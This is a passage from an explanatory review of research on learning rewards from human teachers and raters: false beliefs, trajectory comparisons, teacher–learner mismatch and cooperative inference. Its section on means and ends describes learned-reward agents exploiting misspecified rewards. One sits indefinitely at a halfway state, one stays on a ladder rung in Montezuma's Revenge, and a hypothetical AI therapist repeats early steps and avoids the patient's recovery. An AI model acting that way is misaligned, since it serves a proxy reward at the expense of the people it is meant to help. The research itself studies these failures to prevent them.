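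The same kind of reversal occurred with real people. In an online study, participants rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could use an umbrella to stay dry but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a simpler mobile robot. Gong and Zhang excluded people who failed a check or answered too quickly, which left 12 participants in each group.

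The researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less than the mobile robot, but people expected it to spill more. On a five-point scale, they rated the chance of a spill at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the mobile robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From people's ratings of the robots' behaviour, GeReL correctly inferred that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite.

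With so few people and one question about what they wanted, this result is better evidence that a reversal can happen than of how often it does. GeReL also depends on its assumption about how people rate. Gong and Zhang reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the impossibility result applies only if the learner doesn't know the process that turns wishes and beliefs into ratings. Once a designer fixes that process, each combination of wishes and beliefs predicts particular ratings. But they accept that several combinations may still predict the same ratings, as with the two women who take the road. GeReL relies on its priors to choose among those combinations.

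### Judging a clip by what comes next

Comparisons offer a different way to separate goals from beliefs. In robotics and games, people often compare two short clips of behaviour, called partial trajectories. The usual model scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within it. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives a simple case where this fails. If the only reward is for reaching a treasure and the robot doesn't reach it in either clip, the model implies that people have no preference, but they will usually prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

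Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add a term for what the person expects to happen after the clip:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The first terms are the rewards r for each state s and action a in the clip. V(s_T) is the further reward the teacher expects from the clip's final state. The total is called the "bootstrapped return". The learner puts each clip's total into the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates both r and V from the teacher's choices.

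Suppose a teacher wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and the robot loses 1 point for each step. In clip A it takes one step left, away from the treasure. In clip B it takes two steps towards it. Clip A has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2), but a teacher who believes the left side is a dead end will still prefer B. One who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer A. The model can explain both choices with the same reward function r and a different value function V, so the learner doesn't have to treat the false belief as part of the goal.

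The learner can tell r and V apart because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the last state. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice between them depends only on the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can express what the person wants in the long run and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Any r and V that fit all her preferences between clips then give the right r for her long-run wishes, even if the future she imagines is wrong. The proof also requires her to believe that events in a clip have only a temporary effect on what happens in the long run, so it doesn't fit someone who thinks a fall off a cliff would be permanent.

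The test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One thought the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 600 choices per square, far too many to ask of a real person. In this test, the two clips in each pair ended in different states. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when expectations about the future strongly influenced choices.

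The method also works for people who judge only what happens in the clip, since the learner can set V to zero. It fails if people judge each move against the best one available and are wrong about which is best. In the treasure example, someone who wrongly thinks the left edge leads to the treasure would approve of moving left there, and the learner would treat that move as rewarding in itself.

V also covers only what a person expects after a clip ends. The people who planned Elfie's routes disagreed about what would happen along the way and never saw the outcome, so adding V would not have separated their beliefs from their wishes. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their approach relies on clips that show outcomes as well as actions, so that people can partly judge whether the robot is achieving their goals.

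### When means look like ends

A learner can make a similar mistake even when the teacher's beliefs are true. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. If it assumes people choose only what they enjoy, then in the second case it will mistake a means for an end and keep serving her food she dislikes.

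Marklund and colleagues show that, because of this error, a machine that values the means can do much worse than one that simply does what people do to reach the end. In their example, an agent moves from a starting state to a halfway state, then to a goal, and then back to the start. The agent loses 1 point for each step it spends in the halfway state. It earns a large reward at the goal but can't stay there, and it usually takes a long time to get from the start to the halfway state again.

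Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the starting state. Each round then earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function wrongly gives the halfway state 5 points, because people were pleased to see the agent arrive there. Under this function, going round earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

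Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends produces this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that standard methods can cause the confusion. If people compare single steps from the same state and take the future into account, a learner that uses partial return will learn how promising each state is, not how rewarding. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

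The danger is greatest when an agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay at a promising point on the way. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could behave the same way. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder often begins by asking patients to resist an urge for a minute or so, then gradually extends the time. If a system learns from comparisons of therapy transcripts that these first short successes are good in themselves, it could keep repeating them and never move on, especially since a patient who recovers will stop coming and provide no more reward. The company would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step instead.

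## What if the teacher is wrong about the learner?

A teacher can know the task perfectly and still choose the wrong examples because she misjudges what the learner might believe. In the cup example, the teacher was wrong about how likely the robot considered each conclusion. Real teachers can also overlook entire kinds of conclusions that a newcomer would consider.

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested this with pictures of a machine and five blocks, A to E. The machine lit up whenever B and E were both on top of it, whatever else was there. The researchers told 20 online participants this rule and asked them to teach it with between three and 20 examples, each showing some blocks on the machine and whether it lit up. They also told these teachers that the learners would know nothing about how the machine worked. (A journal version, *When Naïve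 Pedagogy Breaks Down*, followed in 2023.)

The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, well above the minimum. They rated their confidence that a newcomer would learn the rule at an average of 6.05 on a seven-point scale, and nobody chose less than five.

Ten new people then saw each teacher's examples, which made 200 learners in all. They predicted whether each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would light the machine. Half made at most one mistake, while the other half got 70.6 per cent right on average. When the learners explained the machine in their own words, 104 gave the correct rule and 42 named the wrong combination of blocks. Another 45 had looked for something else, such as the distance between the blocks or whether the letters spelled an English word.

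To find out whether the examples were the problem, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner that used Bayes' rule and assumed the teacher was helpful. When the learner considered only single blocks and combinations joined by "and" or by "or", the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers led it to assign the right rule a probability above 95 per cent. They then let it also consider rules that mix "and" with "or", such as "B together with either C or E". With these extra alternatives, the examples from only five teachers were enough.

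A second simulated learner checked only which rules fitted the teachers' examples and ignored why the teachers had chosen them. It became 95 per cent sure of the right rule for 13 teachers when it considered the smaller set of rules, and for two when it considered the larger set. Assuming that the examples were chosen to teach therefore helped a little with these real teachers, unlike those in Milli and Dragan's test, but it made much less difference than the range of rules the learner considered.

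Aboody and colleagues then showed the same examples to 200 more people, who had first learned how two similar machines worked. One machine needed a single block and the other needed three, so these learners had reason to think about blocks rather than spacing or spelling. Average accuracy rose from about 85 to 92 per cent, and the share who stated the right rule rose from 52 to 75 per cent. Only seven people gave the wrong kind of explanation, but 39 still named the wrong blocks, almost as many as before.

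The second experiment supports the view that the teachers had misjudged the learners' starting beliefs, though nobody asked the teachers what they thought those beliefs were. The teachers may never have thought of spacing or spelling, or they may have assumed that a few examples would rule them out. Aboody and colleagues also acknowledge that the online format may have stopped teachers from giving some kinds of example. Whatever the reason, the teachers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their lessons had worked.

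### Raters who imagine the wrong agent

People who compare behaviours also rely on a picture of the learner, as did the rater who preferred the short route along the cliff because she expected perfect driving. Dandekar and colleagues build this expectation into a model of how people compare two clips. Their rater judges each action in a clip by its advantage:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher expects if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as she imagines it would. V(s) is the total she expects if it behaves that way from the start. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what she expects from this agent. A clip's score is the sum of its advantages, with later steps counting for less. The scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, with a temperature that allows for mistakes.

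The older regret model uses the same formula but assumes the teacher always imagines a flawless agent. Dandekar and colleagues let her imagine any agent, good or bad.

In one of their examples, an agent can make a safe move, which earns nothing, or a risky one, which leads to a second choice between winning 10 points and losing 10. If the agent wins with probability p, the risky move is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, so it is better than the safe move only if p is more than one half. A rater who expects the agent to win 90 per cent of the time values the risky move at 8 points and prefers it. But if the trained agent wins only 30 per cent of the time, the move is worth −4 points. A rater who is too pessimistic makes the opposite mistake and teaches a capable agent to avoid the risky move.

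Dandekar and colleagues define the rater's ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained agent, given the clips she has to compare. If she could give unlimited, error-free comparisons and the agent could learn any behaviour, she should imagine a flawless agent. If she can give only a few comparisons or the agent is limited, she may do better to imagine a worse one. They acknowledge that working out the ideal belief may require knowledge that no rater has.

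### How much a wrong belief can cost

They also prove a limit on the damage:

J(trained agent) ≥ J(best achievable agent) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the total reward an agent can expect. The rater's error, δ, is the difference between the value she assigns to one action in one situation and the ideal value. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 points counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

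The fraction 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the discounted value of receiving one point at every step forever. The bound is therefore the discounted loss of an agent that loses δ points at every step because of the same mistake. With an error of 2 points, the agent can lose at most 6.7 points when γ = 0.7, 20 points when γ = 0.9 and 200 points when γ = 0.99.

The real loss is usually smaller. If the agent spends only 5 per cent of its discounted time in the situation the rater misjudged, an error of 2 points with γ = 0.9 causes a loss of at most 1 point instead of 20. An error too small to change which action the rater prefers causes no loss.

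The proof requires strong assumptions. The rater compares a finite number of single actions and never chooses at random. The agent learns a separate action for each situation and obeys every preference. The main theorem covers only one error. For several errors, the paper sets δ to the largest error, but this can understate the loss. For example, if the rater undervalues the best action by 2 points and overvalues another by 2, she may prefer an action that is almost 4 points worse.

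The bound also needs δ to measure how far the rater's estimate is from the trained agent's real performance. The paper instead measures δ from the nearest belief that would have produced the right preferences, which can understate the error. In the risky-move example with γ = 0.9, the move is worth 9 points if the agent would learn to win every time. A rater who gives the agent a 49 per cent chance of winning values the move at −0.18 and prefers the safe one, which costs the agent all 9 points. But a belief just above 50 per cent would have led her to the right choice, so δ is only about 0.18 by the paper's definition, and the formula would limit the loss to 1.8 points. The bound is best understood as showing that errors matter more when an agent has to plan further ahead.

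### Is an accurate belief always best?

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid of 49 squares. The agent started in one corner and had to reach a goal in an adjacent corner, with two cliff squares on the edge between them. It earned 200 points for reaching the goal, lost 200 for falling and lost 1 for each step. At every step, the agent had a fixed chance of moving at random, which training could not remove. A simulated rater compared the agent's routes using an assumed value for that chance, which could be right or wrong.

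The table gives the average return of the trained agent, with accurate raters in bold:

| Rater's assumption | Agent never moves at random | Agent does so 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

An agent that moved at random half the time got a return of −8.45 when trained on the preferences of a rater who assumed it was flawless, compared with −7.36 when the rater had an accurate view of it. The agent learned from the first rater to walk close to the cliffs, where a random move often sent it over.

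Accurate raters did best in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time, which earned 3.11 with a rater who assumed it was flawless and only 1.47 with an accurate one. A more accurate assumption did not always help either. For the agent that moved at random most often, a rater who assumed 10 per cent random moves did worse than one who assumed none.

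In this grid, the largest losses came from underestimating a good agent, although the cliff story suggests that overconfidence is the main danger. Assuming that a flawless agent would move at random 30 per cent of the time led to a loss of 6.2 points, while assuming that the clumsiest agent was flawless led to a loss of 1.1. A different layout could reverse this, so the table doesn't show whether a designer should prefer to overestimate or underestimate an agent.

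### Do real raters think about ability?

The grid experiment assumes that a rater's beliefs affect her preferences. To test this with people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants online to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither video.

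Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but one was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in the first clip and stayed behind it in the second. Someone who doubted the car's ability would have more reason to prefer the second clip, even though the overtaking in the first went perfectly.

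Only 146 participants passed the attention checks, which required them to prefer good driving strongly and with extreme confidence. The researchers randomly removed eight more to make the groups equal, which left 138 people, 46 in each group. They then averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

People who had seen the crash chose safer driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about twice as often as the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

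The result shows that a short video can change what people prefer, but the effect was small and appeared only when comparing the two extremes. The researchers also discarded almost half the participants and all the less confident answers, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain. Written comments suggested that the crash video lowered people's opinion of the car. But the study did not train a car on the answers or estimate how much of the change in preferences was due to that lower opinion, although Shaheen and colleagues had made such an estimate for beliefs about slippery ground.

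Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations. They also suggest alternating between collecting preferences and training, and showing raters the latest version of the agent each time. This would keep raters up to date, but in the theory the agent's behavior after training is what matters. A rater who has just watched a clumsy early version may expect too little of the finished one.

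### When teacher and learner see different things

A teacher may also be wrong about what the learner perceives. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this in an online game with 164 pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher saw the objects' values, while the learner saw only shapes and colours that indicated them. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values and triangles were worth nothing, while colour showed the size of the value.

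After each of the 10 rounds, some teachers sent the learner a chat message and others demonstrated by playing the same round themselves. Half of the design gave teachers a view of the learner's screen as well as their own. The remaining teachers saw only the values, so they had no idea which shapes and colours the learner was looking at. The learners' average final scores were:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw the shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
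|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

When the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw, learners taught by chat averaged 59, the same as people who played alone, so chat didn't help on average. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw.

The messages show why. Teachers who saw the learner's screen could state a general rule, such as that pink circles were worth the most. The others had to refer to particular objects by position or order, as in "top left corner is the best". That was true for the round just played but helped the learner little in the next one, where the objects were in different places. A demonstrator doesn't need words for the features, because she collects the valuable objects and the learner can look for what they have in common.

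Demonstrations conveyed a cruder lesson, however. Learners who watched them tended to favour circles in general, and only those who received messages from teachers with a shared view gave enough weight to the best combination of shape and colour. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examined this trade-off in two larger experiments. In the first, with 208 pairs, all the teachers saw the features. Language conveyed the rules more accurately than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. In the second, with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teacher again made teaching by language worse, but not teaching by demonstration.

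Most demonstrators in these experiments behaved like literal teachers, although they knew a learner was watching. In the second 2023 experiment, 75 per cent of demonstrations earned the highest possible score. Teachers in the 2020 game could have collected a single object to reveal its value, without any loss to themselves, but the researchers found no clear strategy of this kind. A pragmatic learner that expected carefully chosen examples would have misread these people.

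The participants also rated how hard the game was. When the rule was moderately complex, teachers found it easy to demonstrate, but their learners found the demonstrations hard to interpret. When teachers used language instead, they and their learners agreed about the difficulty. A person who demonstrates a task may therefore have little sense that the lesson is failing.

These results don't show that demonstrations are safe whenever perceptions differ, because only the teachers' view changed and the learners always saw every shape and colour they needed. A robot whose camera can't distinguish pink from yellow would miss the relevant feature in every demonstration it watched. People who rate a model's work can have a restricted view, like the teachers, if they see only part of it.

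### Options the teacher never had

The learner can also be wrong about the teacher's situation, because it has to guess what else a demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies wrong guesses about the choice set, which is the list of options open to the teacher.

Suppose a woman takes a 40-minute bus to work. She has no bicycle, so her only alternative is to walk for 60 minutes. The learner thinks it equally likely that she loses a point for every 10 minutes of travel, because she is in a hurry, or gains a point, because she enjoys the journey. Under the exponential choice formula with a temperature of 1, its conclusion depends on the options it thinks she had (the numbers are invented):

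| Options in the learner's model | Probability of the bus if she is in a hurry | Probability if she enjoys the journey | Belief that she is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus or walk | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Bus, walk or a 20-minute cycle ride | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Bus or cycle ride | 12% | 88% | 12% |

The first row is correct. If the learner wrongly assumes that she could have cycled, her choice of the bus becomes uninformative, because the bus is then neither the quickest nor the slowest option. If the learner also leaves out walking, which she could have done, it infers that she enjoys long journeys.

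Freedman, Shah and Dragan found a similar range of effects. Some mistakes about the choice set neither help nor harm on average, but others can lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should. The damage therefore depends less on the size of the mistake than on whether the imaginary or missing options change how the teacher's choice compares with the rest.

The woman has no reason to correct the error, since she doesn't know that the learner assumes she has a bicycle. If it asked why she hadn't cycled, she could tell it that she doesn't have one.

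### Learners that report back

The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' experiment never heard from their learners. People can do better when learners respond. *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching* (2024) reports two online experiments with 312 adults, in which teachers took learners' background knowledge into account and adjusted their examples in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they already knew.

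A machine can give feedback too, but the most useful thing to report depends on what the teacher already thinks the machine knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, proposed a robot that tracks what the teacher thinks it knows. Second-order theory of mind (ToM-2) is the ability to work out what someone else believes about one's own beliefs. The robot would also say how sure it is, using phrases such as "I think" or "I'm unsure if", because a teacher might otherwise mistake a guess for firm knowledge and move on too early.

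The same team tested a version of this with people in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026). Participants taught a virtual learner to sort cards into two bins. Each card had a colour, a shape, a number and a fill. A typical rule put red cards in the first bin and blue ones in the second, while green could go in either. Participants taught by placing cards, and after each one the learner stated what it believed.

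A teacher may keep placing red and blue cards because they are the obvious examples of the rule. But if the red cards are also diamonds, they don't show whether colour or shape matters. Callaghan and colleagues gave the ToM-2 learner several models of its teacher. The models differed in how strongly she favoured obvious examples and how strongly she expected replies to mention the rule she had in mind. The learner gave more weight to the models that best predicted her cards. When it detected that she had probably misjudged its knowledge, it told her what it thought she was trying to teach and which alternative was still possible.

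The researchers compared this learner with two that had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fairer, these learners could also make two statements at once, either when the ToM-2 model would have done so or at random times. All 30 people in the analysis taught all three learners. The main measure was each card's informativeness divided by that of the most informative card the teacher could have placed at that point.

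After two-statement replies, people chose significantly more informative cards for the ToM-2 learner than for either of the other learners. Single statements had the same form for every learner, but people still taught better after them when the ToM-2 model decided how much to say than when the timing was random.

The practical gains were less clear. People tended to need fewer cards with the ToM-2 learner, but the overall difference among the three learners was not statistically significant. They did not spend less time teaching it. They rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others) but were not significantly more confident that they understood what it knew. Many found the three learners indistinguishable or equally easy to teach. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to show larger benefits.

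### Teachers who miss part of the lesson

A teacher's accurate picture of the learner can become outdated when somebody else teaches it. For example, one person in a household might teach a robot where the cutlery goes, and another might later teach it where the mugs go. When the first person returns, she may waste time teaching it about mugs, which it already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* calls the gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes "teacher-model drift".

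The paper measures this drift in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the possibilities. Suppose 64 reward functions were equally likely at first, and a second teacher has since narrowed them down to 16. The first teacher still thinks all 64 are possible, so the drift is log₂(64/16), or 2 bits. She chooses a comparison that she expects to rule out 48 of the 64, which would also give the learner 2 bits. If the second teacher has already ruled out those same 48, the learner gains nothing.

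In an idealised setting with no errors, the paper proves that:

information the learner gains ≥ information the teacher expects it to gain − drift

This is a worst case, because her comparison may rule out some possibilities that the second teacher left open. The learner can remove the drift with an "understanding statement", here a pair of arrangements in which it marks the one it thinks is better. It could choose a pair that summarises its average belief, but the ToM-2 version chooses the pair that will correct as much as possible of what it thinks the teacher has wrong. In the example, the learner would use the best statement to tell her that those 48 reward functions are no longer possible.

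The paper first tested this in simulation, with four teachers who took turns of two rounds each and didn't see one another's lessons. It compared how many rounds a learner needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward. For a reward with 20 features, the reported rates work out at roughly:

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| The learner | 32 |
| Teachers who always knew what the learner believed | 16 |
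| Teachers with no information about one another's lessons | 22 |
| Teachers who received ToM-2 statements | 19 |

Even teachers with an outdated picture of the learner were more efficient than a learner that chose its own questions. A learner that doesn't know the answer can expect at most one bit from each yes-or-no question, whereas a teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that rules out more than half of the possibilities. The ToM-2 statements recovered about half of the loss caused by the drift. The simpler summaries did not help at this size and sometimes made the results slightly worse.

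In the paper's next experiment, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons were hidden. With ToM-2 statements, the robot ended closer to the true reward than with no statements or with summaries. But the hidden teacher always knew exactly what the robot believed, and its lessons contributed to that result. During people's own turns, the robot improved more with ToM-2 statements than with none, but not significantly more than with summaries.

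These effects were all small, the largest being an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. People also differ from the simulated teachers, who absorb every statement fully. The robot assumed that people did the same, and that they updated their beliefs about the robot exactly as it would have. If they forgot or misread a statement, its estimate of their beliefs would also become outdated.

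### Comparing the lesson with the intention

A more direct way to find misunderstandings is to ask teachers what they are trying to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, did this with 150 people online, who taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to Sudoku, with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each of up to 25 lessons, a person showed the robot three tokens and described the lesson's purpose in at most 10 words. The robot saw only the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue", and three of different colours taught it that colours could be unique.

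A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, matched the person's description to a list of concepts. The program then calculated a Mental Model Mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

If someone tries to teach "large" with three tokens that all happen to be small, the robot learns "small" and the mismatch score is 1. The score is also 1 if the robot learns nothing, and 0 if it learns only what the person intended.

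The formula doesn't quite fit one of the paper's own examples. A person wants to teach both unique shapes and unique colours, but shows tokens with three colours and only two shapes. The robot learns only the colours. Richter and colleagues give this a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1, or 0, which would mean a perfect match, because it doesn't count concepts that the person intended and the robot missed. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5 here, but would not count extra concepts that the robot learned by accident.

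One group of 50 received feedback based on this score, a second was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received neither. Everyone saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson. The groups' average teaching scores were 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88, or 81, 73 and 68 per cent of the maximum. The first group did clearly better than the third, but its advantage over the second was borderline. That difference was just significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

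Richter and colleagues conclude that mismatch feedback also improved people's understanding of how the robot learned, since they taught it more concepts over time. Their questionnaire doesn't support this. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning, people who got mismatch feedback averaged 2.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.24 for simple feedback and 2.28 for none. They also rated their feedback the least helpful. Mismatch feedback may have steered people away from lessons that didn't work without showing them why. If so, they could make the same mistakes with another robot.

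## How much must teacher and learner share for the data to be reliable?

Teacher and learner never share every expectation, so in practice we need to know how quickly a lesson gets worse as their expectations diverge. Mathematicians have studied this with cooperative inference, the pair of equations that Yang and colleagues use to link the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions. Many of the results are reassuring, but they depend on substantial assumptions about how teachers choose examples and how much teacher and learner already share.

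### Solving the equations with a table

Suppose a robot has to prepare a tray for either an evening's reading or breakfast. Its teacher can't tell it which, but she can put one thing on the tray, a newspaper or a mug. The table shows how often someone who wasn't trying to teach would start with each. (The tray is invented, but the numbers come from an example by Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*.)

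| | Reading | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mug | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both wishes are equally likely at first, and the teacher has no preference between the two objects. The solution then takes these steps:

1. A literal robot divides each row by its total. If it sees the newspaper, it gives reading a probability of 0.75/1.25, or 0.60. If it sees the mug, it gives breakfast 0.50/0.75, or 0.67.
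2. The teacher expects this, and picks each object in proportion to how strongly it would lead the robot to her wish. She therefore divides each column of the new table by its total. If she wants reading, she now picks the newspaper with probability 0.60/0.93, or 0.64.
3. The robot expects this in turn and divides the rows again.
4. The two continue until the numbers stop changing.

| | Reading | Breakfast |
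|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.634 | 0.366 |
| Mug | 0.366 | 0.634 |

Each column of the final table gives the teacher's choices, and each row gives the robot's conclusions. The procedure, called Sinkhorn scaling, also works with unequal priors, but the column totals must then be proportional to those priors.

Rescaling never changes the cross-ratio, which is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product of those on the other. It is 3 in both the original table, (0.75 × 0.50)/(0.50 × 0.25), and the final one, 0.634²/0.366². The method therefore can't make weak clues strong. The robot identifies the right wish 53.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53.3 per cent if neither side thinks about the other.

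### Changing one prior by 0.1

Now suppose the robot gives reading a prior of 0.6 and thinks the teacher knows this, while she still assumes 0.5. Its columns must add up to 0.6 and 0.4, its rows to 0.5 each, and the cross-ratio is still 3. If x is the entry for newspaper and reading, these conditions give:

x(x − 0.1) = 3(0.5 − x)(0.6 − x)

The solution is x ≈ 0.364. Dividing by the row total of 0.5 gives the robot a 72.8 per cent belief in reading when it sees the newspaper, instead of 63.4 per cent. When it sees the mug, its belief is 47.2 per cent instead of 36.6. Changing the prior by 0.1 has moved both beliefs by about 0.1.

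The average success rate hardly changes, but the average probability that the robot assigns to the right answer rises from 54 to 63 per cent when the teacher wants reading and falls from 54 to 43 per cent when she wants breakfast. An average over all users would hide the loss to those who want the less expected thing.

If the teacher had known about the robot's new prior, the figure for breakfast would have been 44 per cent. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the prior itself. In the cup example, most of the loss came from the teacher not knowing the robot's prior.

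### Small differences and how to repair them

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that this mild response is typical of the method. They treat cooperative inference as a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that began with finding how to reshape a pile of earth with the least work. In cooperative inference, they move probability between hypotheses and data instead of earth.

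They show that the solution is continuous, meaning that the differences in the result shrink to zero as the differences in the priors and the table do. If the table contains no zeros, the solution is also smooth, with no sharp corners, and they give a formula for its slope.

Two parties who discover a difference can use the slope to correct their plan without solving the equations again:

new plan ≈ old plan + slope × difference

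In the tray example, the robot's belief in reading after it sees the newspaper has a slope of 1, so the shortcut predicts a rise from 63.4 to 73.4 per cent, close to the true figure of 72.8. In simulations with larger tables, Wang and colleagues found that the shortcut helped a little when the priors had changed and a lot when the table entries had changed. But to use it, the teacher and learner must know that they differ and by how much, and a teacher who never hears from her learner can't know this.

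Many earlier models, including the one behind Fisac and colleagues' kitchen robot, stop after one or two rescaling steps. In simulations where one party's table had some wrong entries, continuing the rescaling until it converged made communication more robust than stopping after one step.

### When a small error spreads

The result also depends on how strongly teacher and learner favour the best option. Wang and colleagues model this by raising every entry in the table to a power λ and then rescaling. In the tray example, λ = 2 raises the cross-ratio from 3 to 9 and the chance that the teacher picks the newspaper for reading from 63 to 75 per cent, and λ = 10 raises that chance to 99.6 per cent. A high λ improves communication when teacher and learner share a table, but may make it much worse when their tables differ.

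In one of the paper's examples, a teacher has three rules and three examples. The entries show how well each example fits each rule:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Example B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Example C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Example C can only mean rule 3, so a teacher with rule 3 in mind would use C. B must then mean rule 2, and by the same reasoning A must mean rule 1. If the teacher and learner both have this table, rescaling leads them to the same answer and the learner always infers the right rule.

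Suppose the learner's table has 0.1 instead of 0 for example C and rule 1. The learner then thinks that C might mean rule 1, so the argument loses its starting point. A different code, in which A means rule 2, B means rule 3 and C means rule 1, becomes possible and is actually the better fit. The learner's success rate falls from 100 per cent to 41 per cent with λ = 1, 32 per cent with λ = 2 and 3 per cent with λ = 10. (For λ = 2 the paper prints 25 per cent, apparently a slip.)

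With λ = 1, even a much smaller error, an entry of 0.001 instead of 0, would reduce success to 76 per cent. The loss does vanish as the error approaches zero, consistent with the continuity result, but it vanishes slowly. Teacher and learner therefore need to agree on which examples are impossible as well as which rules are likely.

### Many lessons in a row

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* extends the method to a series of examples. After each one, teacher and learner rescale the table, using the learner's latest belief as the new prior. If the teacher puts down a newspaper twice, the robot's belief in reading rises to 63.4 and then 75.8 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian learner, using the original table throughout, would reach 60 and then 69.2 per cent.

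The paper's main theorem is that the learner's belief converges on the truth if the teacher and learner share a table, the teacher knows the learner's prior, and that prior doesn't rule out the truth. In simulations with random tables, the learner in a cooperative pair usually learned faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner.

The theorem doesn't cover mismatched priors, so Wang, Wang and Shafto studied them by simulation. They used five random tables with three rules and three with four rules, varied the learner's prior while the teacher kept assuming the same one, and ran 10,000 teaching sequences for each combination. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the difference. They conjecture, but do not prove, that:

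long-run success > 1 − (difference between the priors) / (prior the teacher assumes for the truth)

With only two rules, it is possible to work out the exact answer, which the paper doesn't give:

long-run success = (learner's real prior for the truth) / (prior the teacher assumes for it), or 1 if that is smaller

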